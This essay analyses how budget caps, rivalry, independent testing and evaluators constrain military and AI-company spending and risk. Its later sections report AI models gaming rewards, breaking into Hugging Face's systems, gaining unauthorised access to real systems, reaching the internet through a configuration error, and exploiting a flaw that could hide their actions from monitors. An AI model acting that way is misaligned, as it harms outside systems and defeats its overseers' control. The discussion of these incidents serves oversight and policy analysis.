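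Military services that share a capped budget have good reason to look for faults in one another's weapons. In April 1949 Defense Secretary Louis Johnson cancelled a new Navy aircraft carrier. Naval officers then told Congress that the Air Force's B-36 bomber was slow and vulnerable, a subject the Air Force had not been eager to discuss. Congress also had to deal with an anonymous document, written by a civilian in the Navy department, that falsely alleged corruption in the purchase of the bomber. A sponsor that learns about a program's faults from its rivals therefore still has to check their claims.

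The Korean War ended Truman's ceiling on defence spending in 1950, and spending more than tripled within three years. Few people would want a ceiling to stop a government from paying for a war, but a government can put ordinary spending in the war budget. The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped the regular defence budget and exempted money for operations abroad. For fiscal 2020, the first Trump administration requested about $98 billion for ordinary costs through the exempt account. Congress largely refused but raised the cap, as it had several times before.

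The 2027 request for autonomous warfare would similarly bypass the regular budget, since nearly all of it depended on reconciliation. Novelly reported that Trump's plans for ships and munitions also depended on it. A cap covering money from every source would prevent this, but it would need an exception for emergencies, and agencies would argue about what counts as one.

### McNamara's comparison of programmes

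A sponsor with a budget ceiling still has to choose between programmes. Before 1961 the Pentagon's budget listed costs by type, such as pay, construction and equipment, so a defence secretary could not easily see when two services were buying weapons for the same job. Robert McNamara's comptroller, the economist Charles Hitch, introduced the planning-programming-budgeting system to fix this. It grouped weapons by purpose and projected their costs several years ahead. Bombers, Minuteman missiles and Polaris submarines appeared side by side, and a staff of analysts under Alain Enthoven compared how much each would add for its cost.

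This reduces the secrecy about costs on which Niskanen's agencies depend. The cancellation of Skybolt shows how the system could work. McNamara had fully backed the bomber-launched missile in 1961, but by the end of 1962 it had become more expensive and had failed its first tests. He cancelled it because Minuteman and Polaris could do much the same work.

Following the same approach, McNamara pressed the Air Force and the Navy to share one new aircraft, the TFX, which he expected to save about $1 billion. But two programmes that look like duplicates in a table may have different jobs. The Navy needed an aircraft that could operate from carriers, and its version of the TFX grew too heavy for them. Congress stopped funding that version in 1968.

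Better information does not limit spending by itself either. Kennedy had told McNamara to work out what forces the country needed without an arbitrary budget ceiling, so a service that won the analytical argument could expect to get the money. Melvin Laird, the second defense secretary after McNamara, resumed giving each service a budget figure at the start of the cycle. The comparison is probably most useful when the budget is set first, because it then helps the sponsor decide what to give up.

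An office that finds faults in other people's programmes also attracts opposition. In 2023 the House Armed Services Committee proposed abolishing Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, the current successor to Enthoven's office, but the final law kept it.

### Assigning the mission

A sponsor can prevent duplication more directly by giving each job to one agency, as the chiefs tried to do at Key West. But that agency may then neglect the job, and no other agency will be allowed to do it.

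In 2007 the Air Force asked to manage the purchase of all the armed forces' larger drones, partly to avoid duplication. The Army, which was developing its own, objected, and the Pentagon refused the request. In April 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates told an Air Force audience that getting more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth". If the Pentagon had agreed to the request, soldiers would have depended for drones on the service whose pace had frustrated Gates. But because it refused, the Army and the Air Force bought similar aircraft from the same manufacturer.

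### Independent testing

Satellite photographs helped end belief in the missile gap because they gave the CIA evidence outside the Air Force's control. Tests can provide similarly independent evidence for checking claims about a country's own weapons. An *operational test* shows whether ordinary troops can use a weapon in realistic conditions, which is close to the capability being claimed.

Congress created an independent office to oversee weapons testing in 1983, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, and must give a judgement on each major weapon before it goes into full production. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun that had already cost about $1.8 billion, after tests showed it was only slightly better than the weapons it would replace.

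In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said that a review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work probably overlapped, because each service also tests its own weapons, but the overlap is useful when the second tester has no stake in the result. The order left the office's legal duties in place, so about half as many people had to carry them out.

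The cut matters more if the Pentagon buys autonomous weapons quickly. The Cipher Brief reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon promised to buy at least 500 Blackbeard hypersonic missiles a year from Castelion, a young company, once the missile passes testing and validation. The Pentagon hopes to buy more than 12,000 over five years. The testing condition is sensible, but officials who have announced such an order will want the missile to pass. Emil Michael, the technology chief who cited Castelion as a success, also oversees the centre that manages the Pentagon's test ranges. That is a good reason to keep a separate test office that doesn't answer to him.

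### Arms-control caps

An arms-control treaty limits what a military service can ask for and weakens the argument that the enemy is building more. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences to two sites each, later reduced to one. The United States finished one site, in North Dakota, and began to close it within months because Congress thought it wasn't worth the money. The treaty did not force that decision, but it prevented the Army from arguing for a dozen more sites to make up for the weakness of one.

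A companion agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. It didn't limit warheads, so both countries put several on each missile, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. The Joint Chiefs also made their support for the agreement conditional on new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. A cap may therefore shift competition to whatever it doesn't limit, and the sponsor may have to fund other programs to win the services' support.

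A treaty on AI would face the same difficulty. Inspectors could count chips in a large data centre more easily than they could measure what a model can do, but developers keep getting more capability from each chip, much as missile designers fitted more warheads on each missile.

### Should the services cooperate or compete?

American reformers of the 1980s thought the military services cooperated too little. In 1980 a mission to rescue hostages in Iran had failed, and its crews came from different services and had hardly trained together. During the invasion of Grenada in 1983, Army and Navy units had trouble communicating by radio. The Joint Chiefs advised the president as a committee, and General David Jones, a former chairman, complained that its advice was often whatever every service could accept.

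The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff alone the president's principal military adviser. It gave commanders in the field more authority over forces from every service and took the service chiefs out of the chain of command. It also required most officers to serve in a joint post before they could become generals or admirals. Supporters credit the act for the smooth American campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, though months of preparation and a weak opponent must also have helped.

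Harvey Sapolsky, the historian of the Polaris, disagreed with this approach in a 1997 article, *Interservice Competition: The Solution, Not the Problem*. He argued that civilian leaders can't judge a weapon as well as officers can, and that a rival service has the expertise to find the weapon's weaknesses and a motive to report them. Services that cooperate can agree to keep quiet about those weaknesses, present a common list and ask for more money together. Owen Cote, in a 1996 doctoral thesis on the Navy's missile submarines, argued that rivalry could also make a service innovate even when civilians weren't pushing it.

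Suppose two services each have a flawed weapon that costs $80 million a year, and each knows about the other's flaw. If both stay silent, both keep their $80 million. If one exposes the other, the sponsor cancels the rival's weapon and gives the accuser half the money, so the accuser gets $120 million that year. The rival then retaliates, and in every later year the sponsor allows each service only $60 million. The accuser gains $40 million once and loses $20 million a year from then on. Silence is the better choice if a service values a dollar next year at 67 cents or more today. Since services expect to exist for a long time, they should usually stay silent.

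A large new mission makes silence harder to maintain. If the accuser could get 200 in the first year, staying silent would be worthwhile only if a dollar next year were worth at least 86 cents today. The result also depends on the topline. If the sponsor sends all the savings back to the Treasury, the accuser gains nothing, and a service that can get more money just by asking has no reason to start a fight. Sapolsky's remedy therefore requires a fixed topline, such as Truman's ceiling, which was in force when the Navy attacked the B-36.

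The chiefs' joint recommendation of 1961, in which the Army and Navy accepted more Air Force missiles than they had wanted, is some evidence of collusion. It came 25 years before Goldwater–Nichols, at a time when the chiefs were supposedly too competitive. Jones and Sapolsky had much the same worry about advice that hides disagreement. Jones wanted a chairman who could speak for himself, while Sapolsky wanted the services to argue in front of their civilian leaders.

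A chairman can see across the services, but he may be wrong, and officers who hope for a joint post may hesitate to correct him. The act does allow the other chiefs to submit their own views. Rivals are good at finding one another's mistakes but can't be relied on to point out the ones they share, as when the CIA and the Air Force both believed in a large Soviet force.

American defence spending fell by about a third in real terms between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, while the services were becoming more joint, but the Soviet Union also collapsed in those years, so total spending doesn't resolve the argument. A defence secretary could combine the two approaches, because Goldwater–Nichols mostly concerned how the services fight and advise, and left them their own budgets. The secretary could make the services train together and still ask each of them separately what is wrong with the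 others' programmes.

### One office for military AI

The Pentagon has been moving towards central control of AI. Michael told senators in May 2026 that it had put its AI office, DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and three other bodies under his leadership. He said this would let the Pentagon "reduce duplication and increase effort" (transcript, Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). He had also cut a list of 14 critical technologies to six, because the longer list "really did not prioritize anything".

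Michael's phrase describes a plan to spend the savings on more work, as one would expect from a central office with a growing budget. Reducing duplication would then produce more capability per dollar without lowering total spending.

The services still act for themselves. At the hearing, the Navy's witness described its new office for fielding technology within three years. The Army wanted about 11 per cent more for science and technology than the year before, including more for defences against drones. But it planned to rely on commercial investment for autonomy, leaving some of that work to others. Witnesses from the Navy and the Air Force stressed that they were working in line with Michael. Sapolsky would worry about this harmony, but it is weak evidence of collusion because officials who testify together are supposed to defend the same budget.

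Whether a single office is a good idea probably depends on what it supplies. Almost everyone in the Pentagon can use the same general software. Michael said its first department-wide AI platform, GenAI.mil, reached 1.4 million users within a few months, up from 80,000 for the tools before it. Wide use doesn't show that decisions improved, but three services would gain little by each building their own platform. Drones are different because nobody knows which designs will survive against a capable enemy, and several buyers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

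An Autonomous Warfare Command with its own general and purchasing powers would be better placed to compete for funding than the scattered offices it works alongside. The services will have little reason to question its requests if the total defense budget can still grow through reconciliation or a similar process. If Congress fixes the total, they will have a strong reason to object, because money for the command could reduce their own budgets, and some will have officers in the command who know its problems. The command is therefore less likely to raise total spending if Congress sets the total first.

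### Safety compute and company boards

An AI company's executives can set limits that a legislature wouldn't have time to design. For example, they can reserve compute for safety work, as OpenAI tried to do for its Superalignment team, with little success.

OpenAI adopted a different kind of rule in August 2026. It now requires automated monitors to watch all *reinforcement learning* (training by reward) and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the compute used to run the models being watched. The compute used for monitoring grows with the activity it covers, and a research team can't do a run without it. On a fixed number of chips, a 20 per cent overhead reduces the work done by about a sixth. If executives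 can buy more chips, the rule may instead add to the company's demand for compute. OpenAI can also relax the rule at any time.

A company's board can in theory overrule its executives. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not stop the people who made the company valuable from leaving. A board facing similar opposition seems unlikely to order a long pause in training.

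### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The table lists the main interruptions at the two companies.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or undid | What prompted it |
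|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three days of training on Mythos Preview | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to training tasks, for about a month | Faulty tasks were outpacing its checks |
| July–August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Parts of the development and release of Astra | Test results under its own safety framework |
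| August | Anthropic | Some hacking tests and higher-risk training | Its models' unauthorised access to real systems |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A model had gained limited internet access |

OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest case of a rule limiting escalation. The company's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets a "Critical" level for models that can attack well-protected systems without human help. In early August, after tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this capability in Astra, and it said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Astra was not involved in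 the Hugging Face break-in.

Even so, the incident may have affected how OpenAI applied the rule. "Cannot rule out" is a judgement, and executives who have just dealt with a break-in are likely to make it more cautiously. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it held its largest planned training run until 28 August and declared Astra safe enough to release on 1 September.

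The two-week pause is a more mixed case. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons, and it told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI later described the pause as following the break-in, and the changes mainly addressed weaknesses the break-in had exposed. OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools, and an existing rule for dangerous models had not been enough to secure the places where OpenAI trained them.

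Anthropic has sometimes slowed parts of its work without an incident prompting it. In April it stopped changing its training tasks because it was producing them faster than it could check them, and because it had found that some runs had accidentally trained on models' private reasoning. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use and put them back only after fixing them. At around the same time it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set conditions that each team had to meet before it could return. These details come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and are hard for outsiders to verify. They suggest that executives can slow down part of a company when its own monitoring shows a problem, at least if a competitor doesn't overtake it in the meantime.

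Anthropic's August pause followed incidents. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic described a narrower pause, which covered the higher-risk parts of reinforcement learning, and said most of that work had resumed by the end of August.

None of these pauses was long enough to slow the growth of AI much, though they may have made the models safer. In tests based on the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI ran those tests itself, and on 20 September, less than four weeks after it restarted its largest run, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company paused training again for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security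 concerns* quotes OpenAI's admission that agents testing the defences had found ways to escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed those weaknesses before it resumed training.

Rivalry helped when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and find the three incidents. But it also makes pausing harder, because a company that stops alone gives its competitors time to catch up. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had weakened that promise to avoid falling behind.

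Anthropic now wants a "lawful, verifiable" way for the whole industry to slow down. Lawfulness matters because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit their output. The armed services' collusion is a problem because it makes programmes larger, whereas an agreement between AI companies could make their programmes smaller. But such an agreement could also protect the biggest companies from new competitors, so a government would have to supervise it.

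### Outside evaluators

A company that checks its own models is like a military service that tests its own weapons. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly its models could behave. Outside evaluators who saw only the finished model did not fill the gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right about this, although it would gain work if evaluators had deeper access.

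In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman promised to match him. By 15 October, Anthropic had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that will publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

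METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported in October that they had used such access to find several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

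Evaluators also have no power to stop a run. The Pentagon's test director has a legal duty to report to Congress, while METR evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI at their invitation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute, which would at least make it harder for a company to choose a test it expects to pass.

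It is still unclear who should pay the evaluators, and employees who fear for their jobs may be reluctant to talk to them. According to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

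### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It runs to one page and has four layers:

- controls on models during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
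- an independent committee of the board that hears from both and sees that the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards themselves. A company could therefore comply by choosing a friendly auditor and an easy test. The signatories accepted that the measures might later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

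For two months the accord had no public timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how they will put their controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have board committees review their compliance by the same date.

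Anthropic and OpenAI had already hired evaluators, so they need to do little more to meet the December deadline. The deadline may have more effect on companies that have said less about outside checks. The accord could help boards and the public learn what the companies are doing, but it doesn't limit how much compute they buy or how fast they train new models. A company that ignored the accord would be embarrassed and might annoy the president, but it would face no legal penalty.

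The government has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate its policy. Trump announced it on 4 October, and it is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days started then, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline. The force's stated purpose includes keeping America ahead in AI, so it will assess the risks of the race while also trying to win it.
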